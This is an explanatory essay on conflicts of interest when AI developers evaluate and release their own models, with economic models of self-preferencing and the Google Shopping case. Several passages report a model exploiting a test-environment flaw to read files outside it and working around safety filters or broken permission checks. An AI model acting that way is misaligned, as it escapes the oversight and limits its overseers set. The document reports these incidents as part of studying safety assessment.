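# Conflicts of interest when AI developers choose and evaluate their own tools

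## The roles an AI developer combines

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. The largest developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also use the models in their own work, publish the test scores customers use to compare models from different companies, judge whether each model is dangerous, and decide when to put it on sale. Their interest in sales could affect how carefully they carry out the other roles. This is a conflict of interest, even if no judgement goes wrong.

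### One model, five roles

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is a general-purpose model with software engineering among its main uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, covers the company's work in more than one role. As the model's maker, Anthropic trained it on web pages, other public and private data, and text generated by other models. Before the release, staff used the model in a pilot while the company monitored its behaviour. An employer that gives its engineers a coding model has chosen a tool for them, as a buyer would, even though no money changes hands.

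Anthropic also evaluated the model's performance. It ran the model through dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and compared it with other companies' models. It generally took competitors' figures from their publications or public leaderboards, but in some cases ran the tests itself. Anthropic also assessed the model's safety, and concluded that without safeguards the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It then decided to put the model on general sale, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Outside testers contributed to the risk findings and the launch decision, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

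Anthropic's launch page for the next version, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), brought the roles together. It described what the company's engineers had done with the model before release and how well it performed, included a section on safety, and listed the price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads).

Each role has its own proper beneficiaries.

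| Role | What the company decides in it | Whose interests should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | What to build and how | Customers and the company's owners |
| Buyer | Which tools its staff use | The company's own work, and the staff who do it |
| Performance evaluator | How good the model is beside its rivals | People who choose a model by the published figures |
| Safety assessor | How dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards suffice | Anyone the model could harm, customer or not |
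| Release decision-maker | Whether, when and to whom to sell | The public, along with customers and owners |

The owners have a fair claim in the first two rows, a partial one in the last, and none in the third and fourth, where a flattering answer is wrong. A second-rate coding tool mostly harms the company itself, but a safety judgement that errs in the company's favour can hurt people who aren't its customers.

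In economics, vertical integration means that one company operates at two or more successive stages of supply, such as making a model and using it to write software. An integrated developer is a company that makes an AI product and also uses it, evaluates it or sells services that depend on it. Internal deployment means any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it publicly. Dogfooding (from "eating your own dog food") means having staff use the company's product at work, partly to find its faults.

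Self-preferencing, a term closer to an accusation, means that a company that controls a choice or a ranking has favoured its own product over a rival's for reasons other than merit. A developer that gives its staff its own model has not necessarily done this. The model may be the best one available, or the only one the company trusts with its code, and avoiding a supplier's profit margin is an ordinary economic reason for a company to use its own product.

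### Conflict, bias, fraud and error

The usual definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who in 1993 separated primary from secondary interests in medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* builds on his work, defining a conflict of interest as circumstances in which a secondary interest could unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is what the role exists to serve, such as a patient's health for a doctor or an accurate estimate of danger for a safety assessor. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and loyalty to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count, but it is not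 necessarily the most corrupting influence. For example, an engineer who has spent a year on a model will want it to do well even if she owns no shares.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, Rodwin rejects the complaint that "conflict of interest" has no agreed definition, arguing that law and public policy have long defined it clearly. Applying the term to AI companies instead of doctors, however, requires care about which duty is involved. A company has no duty to consider its competitors' products impartially when it picks software for its staff, but it takes on a duty closer to a doctor's when it publishes a safety judgement that other people rely on.

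The National Academies committee treated a conflict of interest as a fact about a person's situation that implies no judgment of the person. It did so because outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people affected by a decision also can't tell whether it was sound, and those who can may find out only after the damage is done. These reasons were also the committee's reply to people accused of a conflict, who tend to say that money would never sway them or that critics should look at the quality of their decisions instead.

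A conflict of interest is different from honest error, bias and fraud, though people often confuse it with them. Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 70% of a set of coding tasks, when the true figure is 66%. If a bug in the scoring program counted some failures as passes, that is an honest error, and over many reports such errors should fall on both sides of the truth. If the team tried several ways of running the test and chose the one that gave the highest score, sincerely believing it was the fairest, the figure is biased. If somebody knew the figure was 66% and wrote 70%, that is fraud. The developer has a conflict of interest in all three cases, and would still have one if it had reported 66%.

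Some release decisions also involve what the committee called a conflict of obligation, a clash between two duties, either of which might reasonably come first. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers of computer networks, so delaying its release also has a downside for the public. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its announcement of an earlier model, that it had set the safeguards strictly, even though they blocked some harmless requests, to release the model "both safely and quickly". Quick release may well have served the public, but it also served sales, and outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the company gave each consideration.

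### Deliberate distortion and motivated reasoning

The US Office of Research Integrity observes that researchers may let secondary interests take precedence "knowingly or unknowingly". A manager who sees that a model has failed a safety test and leaves the result out of the report is acting knowingly, so the prospect of punishment may stop her.

The second route is motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches the conclusion that suits her while believing she has followed the evidence. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued that motivated reasoning is far more common than corruption among financial auditors, the accountants companies must by law hire to check their published accounts. They called the process moral seduction because it works by small steps. One year, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of what the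 rules permit. The next year, she can't object to something slightly worse without admitting a mistake, and by the fourth year she and the client are hiding what they did.

Two of the mechanisms they describe seem likely to carry over to AI. The first is that people examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. A safety team that gets an alarming result will look for a fault in the test, and often there is one. If the team does not search as hard after a reassuring result, its conclusions will lean towards reassurance even though every check was reasonable. The second is that people approve a slanted proposal from someone else more readily than they would write one themselves, which matters wherever a reviewer's job is to sign off a colleague's draft.

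Grey areas in a safety assessment leave plenty of room for a developer's interests to influence its judgement. In one test of Fable 5.1's underlying model, Anthropic measured how well a variant without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons, but an assessor who wanted a favourable outcome would also welcome them, and the result alone can't show whether that motive affected the judgement. In the same document, Anthropic made a judgement against its own interest when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents.

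The experimental evidence for motivated reasoning in assessors is decent but somewhat artificial. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not settle. They told half that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations showed no statistically significant difference. But the cases were hypothetical, nobody stood to gain, and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which should have made bias harder to find.

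Their second experiment addresses more directly whether people know they are biased. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company, then privately estimated its value, with extra pay for coming close to a figure from neutral experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but the estimates were some $4.2 million too low. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a partisan answer, were biased in the same direction as those with a stake in the price. The participants were young volunteers playing for a few dollars, so we can infer little about professional safety teams from the size of the effect. Still, taking a side was enough to bias the estimates, which suggests that removing a bonus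 tied to sales would not by itself make an assessor neutral.

A search for incriminating emails may therefore find nothing. Moore and colleagues recall that at US regulators' hearings on auditors in 2000, industry representatives said nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. They argue that proving such a link in one case is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer.

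### Why disclosure alone does little

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it. This is a weak remedy for unnoticed bias, because an assessor who believes her judgement is sound sees nothing to correct, and her readers don't know how far to discount it. A declaration from an AI developer also adds almost no information, since it is already well known that Anthropic, for example, sells Claude.

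Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that people discount advice from a conflicted adviser too little, and that advisers who have disclosed their conflict may exaggerate more, partly because they feel that the listener has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers profited if others picked the worse of two prize draws. Among people advised to pick the worse draw, 52% did so when the conflict was secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, people trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. That awkwardness probably matters little to someone reading a safety report alone, but the tendency to discount conflicted advice too little seems more likely to apply.

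Other experiments have supported disclosure, notably where advisers built up reputations or faced penalties for bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but the objection is reasonable, and it applies to some claims about AI more than others. Customers who use a coding model every day soon learn whether it performs as advertised, so a developer that exaggerates can lose its reputation. There is almost no such feedback on a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, unless that judgement turns out to be badly wrong.

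### Who can assess a model, and why developers do it

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence from first-party assessment by the developer, through second-party assessment by a contractor working for it, to third-party assessment by an independent body. In practice, the line between the last two blurs, because an outside body may reach its own conclusions yet depend on the developer for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Different parties can also handle different parts of a single finding. An outside partner saw Fable 5.1's underlying model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, and Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

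Developers have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. They know how they built the model and can see things that nobody else can. During the pilot, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outsider with a few weeks of access might never have seen behaviour that rare. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) weighs conflicts of interest against the information and skill that a test requires. It keeps AI companies as one of four options for developing evaluations, alongside governments, government contractors and grant-funded outsiders.

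Speed is another reason, because a developer can test successive versions during training, before outsiders have anything to examine. This advantage shrinks after release. *FLARE-AI* points out that a much larger pool of outside researchers can then respond quickly to new problems.

Some of the secrecy is justified. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that developers should withhold some details, such as how they think someone might use a model to build a weapon. But they add that companies in other industries routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms, so the need for confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish material than to refuse outside checks.

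A developer has a strong incentive to find its model's faults because it will suffer if the model fails, which is much of the point of dogfooding. Accounting firms had the same incentive to protect their reputations, but Moore and colleagues doubted that a distant and uncertain penalty could outweigh the immediate reward of pleasing a client, particularly for an individual auditor whose career depended on that client. Brundage and colleagues see a similar pressure inside AI companies, where safety teams may have to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They add that developers lack credibility as assessors of their own models, while independent assessors may be credible but often lack the access that developers have.

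A developer's expertise and access are reasons to let it run tests, but much weaker reasons to let it be the only judge of the results. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that developers should have to produce the basic analysis of what could go wrong, and that outsiders should be able to challenge it with their own information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position. Its "trust but verify" approach would draw on the industry's expertise while giving others the means to check its safety claims.

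## Why a firm that makes a tool favours it over a rival's

A company that makes a coding tool pays only the running cost when its own engineers use it, but pays full price for a competitor's. That difference alone can lead it to keep using its own tool even when the competitor's is better. It may also have other reasons, including some that benefit the wider economy, some that benefit only the company, and some that are mistakes. A small illustrative model, with invented figures, helps to tell these reasons apart.

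### A model of the choice

Suppose a developer is choosing a coding tool for its engineers. Each month, its own tool does work worth v_o per engineer and costs c_o to run. A rival's tool does work worth v_r, costs the rival c_r to run and sells for p_r. Using its own tool also brings the developer a side benefit, S, because its engineers report faults, its sales team can tell customers that the company relies on its own product, and the rival loses revenue.

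Only part of S, called L, is a gain to society. L includes improvements that follow from the engineers' reports. It excludes the competitor's lost revenue, which benefits one company only at the other's expense. The sales pitch counts only to the extent that customers learn something true from it.

The developer gains v_o − c_o + S from its own tool and v_r − p_r from the rival's, so it switches when

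v_r − v_o > p_r − c_o + S.

For society, the price only moves money from one company to another, and the cost that matters is c_r. Switching is efficient when

v_r − v_o > c_r − c_o + L.

Both conditions ask how much better the rival's tool has to be. The developer sets the bar higher than efficiency requires, by

(p_r − c_r) + (S − L),

which is the rival's profit margin plus the part of the side benefit that helps nobody but the developer.

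Suppose the developer's tool is worth $500 a month per engineer and the rival's is worth $600. Each costs $60 to run, and the rival charges $150. The side benefit is $30, of which $10 is a gain to society.

| | Own tool | Rival's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the developer | 500 − 60 + 30 = $470 | 600 − 150 = $450 |
| Gain to society | 500 − 60 + 10 = $450 | 600 − 60 = $540 |

The developer keeps its own tool and is $20 better off, while society is $90 worse off. The rival's tool is $100 better. It would need to be only $10 better for switching to be efficient, but $120 better for the developer to switch. Of the $110 gap between these thresholds, $90 is the rival's margin and $20 is private benefit. The developer turns down the rival's tool even though it correctly judges that tool to be better.

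The running cost leaves out what the developer spent creating its tool. That is right for a company that sells the tool to outside customers, since it has spent that money whichever tool its staff use. A company thinking of building a tool only for its staff should include the development cost. If development cost $100 a month per engineer, the company's own tool would bring it only $370, and buying one would be better.

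People who build a tool may also overrate it. The volunteers in Moore and colleagues' experiment misvalued a company merely because they had taken a side. If the developer overrates its own tool by b, it switches only when

v_r − v_o > p_r − c_o + S + b,

so each dollar of overrating adds a dollar to the threshold. With b at $40, the threshold goes from $120 to $160. Suppose the rival improves its tool until it is worth $650. Switching would now bring the developer $500 instead of $470, but the developer believes that its own tool brings $510, so it stays put and loses $30 a month per engineer. The error can also go the other way, because engineers who meet their own tool's faults every day may underrate it. If they underrated it by $30 in the original example, the developer would switch, at a small loss to itself and a large gain to society.

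Scarce computing power changes the calculation again. If the developer has more customers than it can serve, each engineer who uses its tool displaces a paying customer. If that customer would have paid $150, internal use costs the developer $150 rather than $60, and the gain from its own tool drops to $380, below the $450 from the rival's. In this example, the developer should switch to the rival's tool once the forgone sale is worth more than $80. This point is well established in the economics of mergers. Kwoka and Slade (2020), in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*, note that a company which earns more by selling an input to outsiders than by supplying its own affiliate faces an opportunity cost, and will use less of the input itself. But forgone sales don't appear on invoices, so a manager who looks only at invoices will underestimate the cost of internal use.

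If the rival is also short of capacity, serving the developer's engineers means displacing another customer, which adds to the rival's cost. A price of $150 may then be close to the true cost, and it is no longer wasteful for the developer to avoid paying it.

### Double markups

The rival's margin matters in a much older argument for vertical integration. Economists call the maker of an input the upstream firm and the company that turns it into a final product the downstream firm. *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (Spengler, 1950) first showed that when both have market power, each adds its own markup, making the final price higher than a single monopolist would choose.

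Suppose one company supplies an AI model, another uses it to sell a coding service, and neither has competitors. Each unit of the service needs one unit of the model, which costs $20 to supply, and the service has no other costs. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − P units. The companies could earn at most $1,600 between them, by selling 40 units at $60. But if each maximizes its own profit, the model maker charges $60 for the model, and the service company adds $20 and charges $80. They then sell 20 units and earn $1,200, of which $800 goes to the model maker and $400 to the service company. A merger would cut the price to $60 and raise their joint profit to $1,600, so customers and owners would both gain.

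This result has strongly influenced competition policy, and Kwoka and Slade think authorities have applied it too freely. If upstream competition already keeps the input's price at cost, there is no double markup to remove. The result also assumes that the downstream firm needs a fixed amount of the input for each unit it sells. But a manufacturer can replace some expensive steel with plastic, and a software company can replace an expensive model with a cheaper one for easy tasks or leave more of the work to its engineers. Such substitution reduces the harm from a markup and makes the benefit of a merger uncertain.

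Kwoka and Slade's most damaging objection is that a contract can often remove the double markup without a merger. In the example, the model maker could sell at its cost of $20 and charge a fixed fee of between $800 and $1,200. The service company would then choose the $60 price by itself, and both would earn at least as much as before. The US Department of Justice took this view of Comcast's merger with NBCUniversal, saying that ordinary negotiations between programme makers and distributors already removed much of any double markup. Kwoka and Slade conclude that a merger should get credit only for savings beyond what a contract could achieve.

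The same remedy is available when a developer chooses a coding tool. The developer would accept the rival's tool at any price below $130, and the rival makes money at any price above $60, so a special deal at $100 would benefit both. Some bias would remain, because even at a price of $60 the developer would choose the rival's tool only if it were $30 better, although $10 better is enough to make it the efficient choice.

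Riordan's survey of the field, *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (2005), finds mixed evidence of double markups among real companies. US cable operators that owned channels sold more subscriptions than those that didn't, as the theory predicts. A study of yoghurt found no double markup between manufacturers and shops, perhaps because their contracts already prevented it or because the manufacturers had no market power.

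The divisions of a merged company also don't always act as a single firm. Kwoka and Slade cite an estimate from US television that divisions of integrated companies valued each dollar of a sister division's profit at only 79 cents. If the team choosing tools at an AI developer did the same, it would count the $30 side benefit as about $24. That difference is too small to change the decision here, but the people who choose the tools may care less about sales than the company's owners do.

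Integration also favours one of the products a company might use or sell, because it removes the markup on that product alone. Kwoka and Slade describe a model by the economist Michael Salinger in which Coca-Cola merges with a bottler that also bottles Dr Pepper. The merged company now has a reason to raise the price of Dr Pepper, since some of the customers who stop buying it will buy Coca-Cola instead, and in some conditions both prices rise. A company that sells its own AI model alongside other companies' models has a similar incentive, so customers who prefer another company's model may pay more even though integration removes a markup.

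### What contracts cannot settle

If a contract can remove the double markup, a company needs some other reason to make its own tool. One reason, from transaction-cost economics, is that contracts are incomplete, so a buyer who depends on a supplier is vulnerable whenever something happens that the contract doesn't cover. Riordan uses the term "contract power" for companies' ability to credibly commit not to take advantage of each other, and integration adds little when that power is strong.

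Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, assume that two companies can't know in advance what kind of input they will need, and that it would be too expensive to write a contract covering every possibility. It therefore matters who controls the equipment and staff when something unexpected happens. An owner can overrule a subordinate manager, while a customer can only complain or leave. Upstream and downstream companies may also invest less if they fear that the other side will use their dependence to demand better terms, which is known as hold-up. A merger can remove that fear, and buyers then gain from the extra investment.

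An AI developer whose engineers have spent a year fitting their work around a rival's coding tool is in a weak position if the rival raises the price, withdraws the version they use or stops serving competitors. The developer may also worry about letting a competitor's software read its unreleased code. The rival can promise not to misuse the code, but the developer would find a breach hard to detect.

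Only some of these risks are losses to society. If the rival withdraws its tool and engineers lose a month's work, the expected loss belongs in the model as a lower v_r. If the rival instead raises its price, it gains what the developer loses. A developer that avoids a rival's tool for fear of a price rise is protecting itself sensibly, but the economy gains nothing unless that fear was also holding back useful investment.

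Integration also has drawbacks. Hart and Tirole point out that managers have less reason to find improvements once the owner of a larger company can take the rewards, and that owners lose a measure of a unit's performance when its shares stop trading separately. A team whose colleagues have to use its tool may have a similar problem, since it can't lose them as customers.

Companies that own a supplier don't always use it. Kwoka and Slade cite research by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, who found that most vertically integrated companies ship nothing from their upstream units to their downstream ones. This counts against assuming that companies always favour what they make, and suggests that they often own two stages of a business for reasons other than supplying themselves.

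### The single-monopoly-profit argument

The side benefit in the model includes revenue denied to a competitor. Some economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, doubted that denying business to competitors was worth much. They argued that a monopolist can take its profit only once, so it gains nothing by extending its control to the next stage of production.

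The figures from the last example show why. The model still costs $20 to supply, but now many equally good companies compete to sell the coding service, and the model maker charges them $60. Competition stops them adding a markup, so customers also pay $60 and the model maker earns the full $1,600. It would earn the same if it took over the coding service. Shutting out a company with a better service would lose it money, because customers will pay more for that service and the model maker can collect the difference through the price of the model. If a model maker in this position does take over the service, it probably expects to save costs or improve the product, and buyers may well benefit.

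The argument is valid, but it depends on several assumptions. Riordan assumes that the upstream monopolist is safe from new competitors, that each unit of output uses a fixed amount of the input, and that buyers must take the monopolist's offer or leave the market. If buyers can bargain or use less of the input, or if a regulator caps its price, the monopolist can't collect the whole profit upstream and may gain from moving downstream.

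One test of the theory used American railways that had a monopoly over part of a route and faced competition on the rest. According to the theory, competition on one part should not change what customers pay, because the monopolist can collect the full monopoly profit on the other. But customers paid noticeably less where there was more competition. Riordan adds that regulation of maximum rates might explain this result, so the test does not settle whether the theory is right.

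The Chicago argument is weak when applied to AI developers because it assumes that the firm starts with a secure monopoly. A developer that competes with several others in both models and coding tools has no guaranteed profit in either market, and it may gain if a rival becomes weaker. But to gain, it must be able to turn the rival's lost sales into higher profits of its own. Theories that followed the Chicago argument describe several ways to do this.

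### How a company can gain by weakening rivals

Foreclosure means denying a rival the customers or inputs it needs to compete. In *A Primer on Foreclosure*, Rey and Tirole (2006) accept that there is only one monopoly profit, but show that a monopolist may be unable to collect it without shutting somebody out. They compare the monopolist to a patent owner selling licences. The first buyer will pay well if few other licences will be sold. Once that buyer has paid, the owner is tempted to sell more, which would make the first licence less valuable. Buyers expect this and offer less from the start.

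Suppose the model maker sells to two coding services instead of many. It would like to sell 20 units to each, for a final price of $60. But after it has made a deal with one, it can earn more by secretly selling 30 units to the other. The price then falls to $50, and the service that paid for its 20 units expecting $60 loses money. Since both services expect this, neither will pay what 20 units would be worth at $60. In the equilibrium that Rey and Tirole think most plausible, each buys about 27 units, the price is about $47, and the model maker earns about $1,420. If it merges with one service and refuses to supply the other, it no longer gains from selling extra units, so the price returns to $60 and its profit to $1,600.

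With the same customers and costs, integration lowers the price from $80 to $60 when it joins two monopolists and raises it from $47 to $60 when it shuts out a competitor. Whether buyers gain depends mostly on how much competition there was before. A rule that forces the supplier to treat all buyers alike can raise the price, as Rey and Tirole point out, because it prevents the secret discounts that were keeping it down.

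The evidence only partly supports this theory. In a laboratory experiment that Riordan describes, players acting as suppliers found it hard to hold back their sales under private contracts, and integration helped them. But players acting as buyers often rejected offers they thought unfair, which limited the suppliers' profits. In the American cement industry, prices of ready-mixed concrete tended to fall and sales to rise as local markets became more integrated, whereas foreclosure should raise prices and reduce sales. Some mergers may still have done harm.

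Two further versions of Hart and Tirole's model come closer to the choice of a tool. In one, which they call "scarce needs", two equally efficient suppliers compete for buyers with limited requirements. A buyer that used to split its purchases between them merges with one and then buys only from that supplier. As long as the other supplier survives, this only moves profit from one company to another, and final customers pay the same. If the lost business drives the other supplier out of the market, the merged company can raise prices. An AI developer that keeps its staff off a rival's tool does much the same thing, but its staff are unlikely to be a large enough share of the rival's customers to threaten its survival. Foreclosure is a greater concern when a company controls what millions of other people use.

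In the "scarce supplies" version, an upstream company has limited capacity and directs it to its own partner. The partner's competitors then lose a source of supply and may leave the market. Computing power fits this description. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* reports that in 2024 demand for the specialised chips used to train AI models exceeded supply, that Nvidia made about 80% of them, and that some developers waited months for time on rented servers. A few large companies that rent out servers also make models or invest in companies that do, so they have a motive to supply themselves and those companies first. Stucke and Ezrachi picture a competitive market as one in which no company operates at more than one level of the supply chain. That seems too strict a standard, given the evidence from cement and cable television that integration can lower prices or increase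 sales.

A company can also profit when a rival stays in business but has higher costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. If the competitors' costs go up, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. Even a tactic that raises everyone's costs is profitable if the price the dominant firm can get for its existing output goes up by more than its average cost. If the price goes up by $5 and the average cost by $2, the firm gains at least $3 on each unit. Unlike a price war, the tactic needn't involve an initial loss.

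Such tactics usually hurt customers, but not always. Salop and Scheffman's more general treatment, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), shows that the price can fall in unusual cases. It also shows that total welfare can rise if production moves from high-cost companies to a low-cost one, even when customers pay more.

Refusing to buy a rival's coding tool would raise the rival's costs only if the rival depended on that business to spread its expenses or improve its product. The danger is greater where an AI developer sells its model to independent companies whose coding tools compete with its own. Suppose the developer earns $20 on each user of an independent tool and $70 on each user of its own. If it charges the independent company more, some users will leave that company's tool, and the developer will lose $20 on each. It still gains overall if more than two in seven of them, about 29%,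 move to its own tool, but in a market with many good tools, most might go elsewhere.

Most of these theories concern mergers, but a developer can also build a new coding tool instead of buying an existing one. This adds a competitor to the market, and Riordan thinks this kind of integration usually raises no competitive concern. Once its own tool is on sale, however, the developer may have a motive to treat independent tools badly.

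### Choosing on other people's behalf

A company that picks a poor tool for its own staff suffers much of the harm itself. This is less true when a company recommends products to others, such as when an AI developer publishes a comparison of models or a shopping site decides which goods to list first. Competition authorities have brought cases accusing Google and Amazon of favouring their own products and services in this way, and economists have modelled such behaviour as "biased intermediation".

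De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, study customers who rely on a biased adviser to choose between sellers. They find that the effect of bias depends on whether the interests of sellers and customers are congruent or conflicting. Interests are congruent when a change that pleases customers also makes each customer more profitable, and conflicting when the seller gains at the customer's expense, as it does from a higher price. With congruent interests, the favoured seller offers a better deal than its rival, and customers may be better off than with an unbiased adviser. With conflicting interests, the favoured seller offers a worse deal and bias harms customers. In an earlier version of the paper, the favoured company invests more than its rival in the first case and charges higher prices in the second.

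If customers pay by usage, a developer whose coding tool is sure to be recommended has a reason to improve it, because each customer will use a better tool more. The developer also has a reason to charge more per use. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger for any particular product.

Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, find that banning a marketplace's owner from selling there can harm consumers, even when the owner copies other sellers' products and favours its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, it is better to let the owner sell but prohibit the copying and favouritism. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, are less favourable to owners selling on their own marketplaces, and set out conditions under which this harms both consumers and independent sellers.

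Even a narrower ban on favouritism could have side effects. *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that favours its own products partly to stop too many sellers from joining. If the law forbids this, the marketplace may charge sellers higher commissions instead, which can keep out too many of them and leave consumers worse off. Under other conditions, the ban attracts more sellers and is beneficial.

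Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, goes further and concludes that the conditions for harmful favouritism are rarely met. Etro extends the single-monopoly-profit argument. If independent sellers compete hard, a marketplace earns most by recommending whatever customers value most, so it will put its own version first only when that version is better for them. In another paper, Etro disclosed consulting work for Amazon. The argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that the conditions are "rarely" met rests on a judgement about which models resemble real markets, and other economists in this literature are less confident.

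Separate ownership may not produce honest advice either, because an adviser that earns money from sales has much the same incentive as the seller. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) models an independent adviser that collects fees from a seller. If the adviser can commit to a fee and a recommendation policy, the outcome is the same as if one company owned both adviser and seller. The recommendations can then be only partly informative when few customers are picky.

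### Efficient, wasteful and mistaken preference

In the tool-choice model, a developer that overrates its own product by $40 will not switch until the rival's is $160 better. The $160 threshold has three parts.

| Part of the preference | Formula | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | c_r − c_o + L | $10 |
| Privately rational but wasteful | (p_r − c_r) + (S − L) | $110 |
| Misjudgement | b | $40 |

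The efficient part covers any real saving in running costs and any improvement from staff feedback. It would exceed $10 if the developer's tool were cheaper to run than the rival's. Protection against disruption or leaks also counts as efficient, though it appears in the model as a lower value for the rival's tool.

The wasteful part of a developer's preference for its own tool comes from avoiding the rival's margin and from benefits the developer gains at someone else's expense. "Wasteful" here describes the choice between two tools that already exist. The rival's margin may also fund the research behind its next tool, so forcing every company to sell at running cost would remove both the waste and much of the investment.

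An outsider will find it hard to tell from a company's choices how much of its preference for its own tool comes from side benefits and how much from overrating the tool. Suppose a developer keeps its own tool although the rival's is $100 better. It may be judging both tools correctly and counting a $30 side benefit, or it may see no side benefit and overrate its own tool by $30. The threshold for switching is $120 either way, and a price cut by the rival would lower it equally. A trial in which engineers compared the tools without knowing who made them could distinguish the two explanations, because it would reveal any overrating without affecting the side benefit.

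Misjudging the tools costs the developer money, so running such a trial is in its own interest. But the wasteful part of its preference is profitable, so it has no financial reason to give that part up, and a more accurate comparison of the tools would not change it.

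## What competition cases and market data show about self-preferencing

Showing that a company prefers its own product is not enough to prove self-preferencing. Most of the evidence comes from companies that rank products for the public or choose them on other people's behalf. It shows that some of these companies favour their own products, but provides less information about how often this leaves customers worse off.

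### Google Shopping

In 2004, Google launched Froogle, a comparison shopping service that listed prices from online shops, in Europe. It faced established competitors and did badly. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced the decision against Google, quotes the words "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document.

Starting in 2008, Google changed how shopping results appeared on its main search pages. It put results from its own shopping service at or near the top, later in boxes with pictures. Rival services could appear only as plain blue links, and Google ranked those links using algorithms that tended to demote comparison sites but exempted its own service. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

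The first search page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the top result on the second page received about 1%. Some of that gap exists because better results rank higher. But the Commission also had evidence that moving the top result to third place halved its clicks, even though its relevance hadn't changed.

Traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany after the change, but the service started small and Google was also improving it. The losses at rival sites are therefore better evidence. After Google demoted them, certain sites suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany, and the Commission could find no other explanation. Some later recovered part of that traffic.

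In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in search. It objected that Google applied one set of rules to its own shopping service and another to everyone else's, and it ordered Google to use the same methods for both. It didn't object to Google's criteria for relevance or to showing shopping results in prominent boxes.

Google replied that the boxes were an improvement for users and that it couldn't show other companies' results as reliably as its own. The EU's General Court rejected this defence in November 2021. It found that Google treated results differently according to where they came from, so a rival's result could never appear in a box, however relevant it was. The court overturned one part of the decision because the Commission had not proved even potential harm to competition in general search, as distinct from comparison shopping,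 but it left the fine unchanged.

EU law rarely makes a dominant company share something it built for its own business. A competitor has to show that it can't operate without the thing, that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that competitor, and that the company has no objective reason to refuse. In its final appeal, Google mainly argued that its boxes fell under this rule and that the Commission had skipped the test. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) that the test did not apply, because rivals already had access to Google's results pages and the case concerned the unequal terms of that access.

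According to the court's summary, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), a dominant company does not automatically break the law by favouring its own products. Google broke it because of the particular circumstances. It dominated a market that was hard to enter and used that position to gain an advantage in a neighbouring one. Comparison sites needed visitors from Google to attract both shoppers and shops, and couldn't replace them from other sources. Users looked mainly at the first few results and assumed that the most visible were the most relevant. Google could therefore drive out an equally good rival by favouring its own comparison service.

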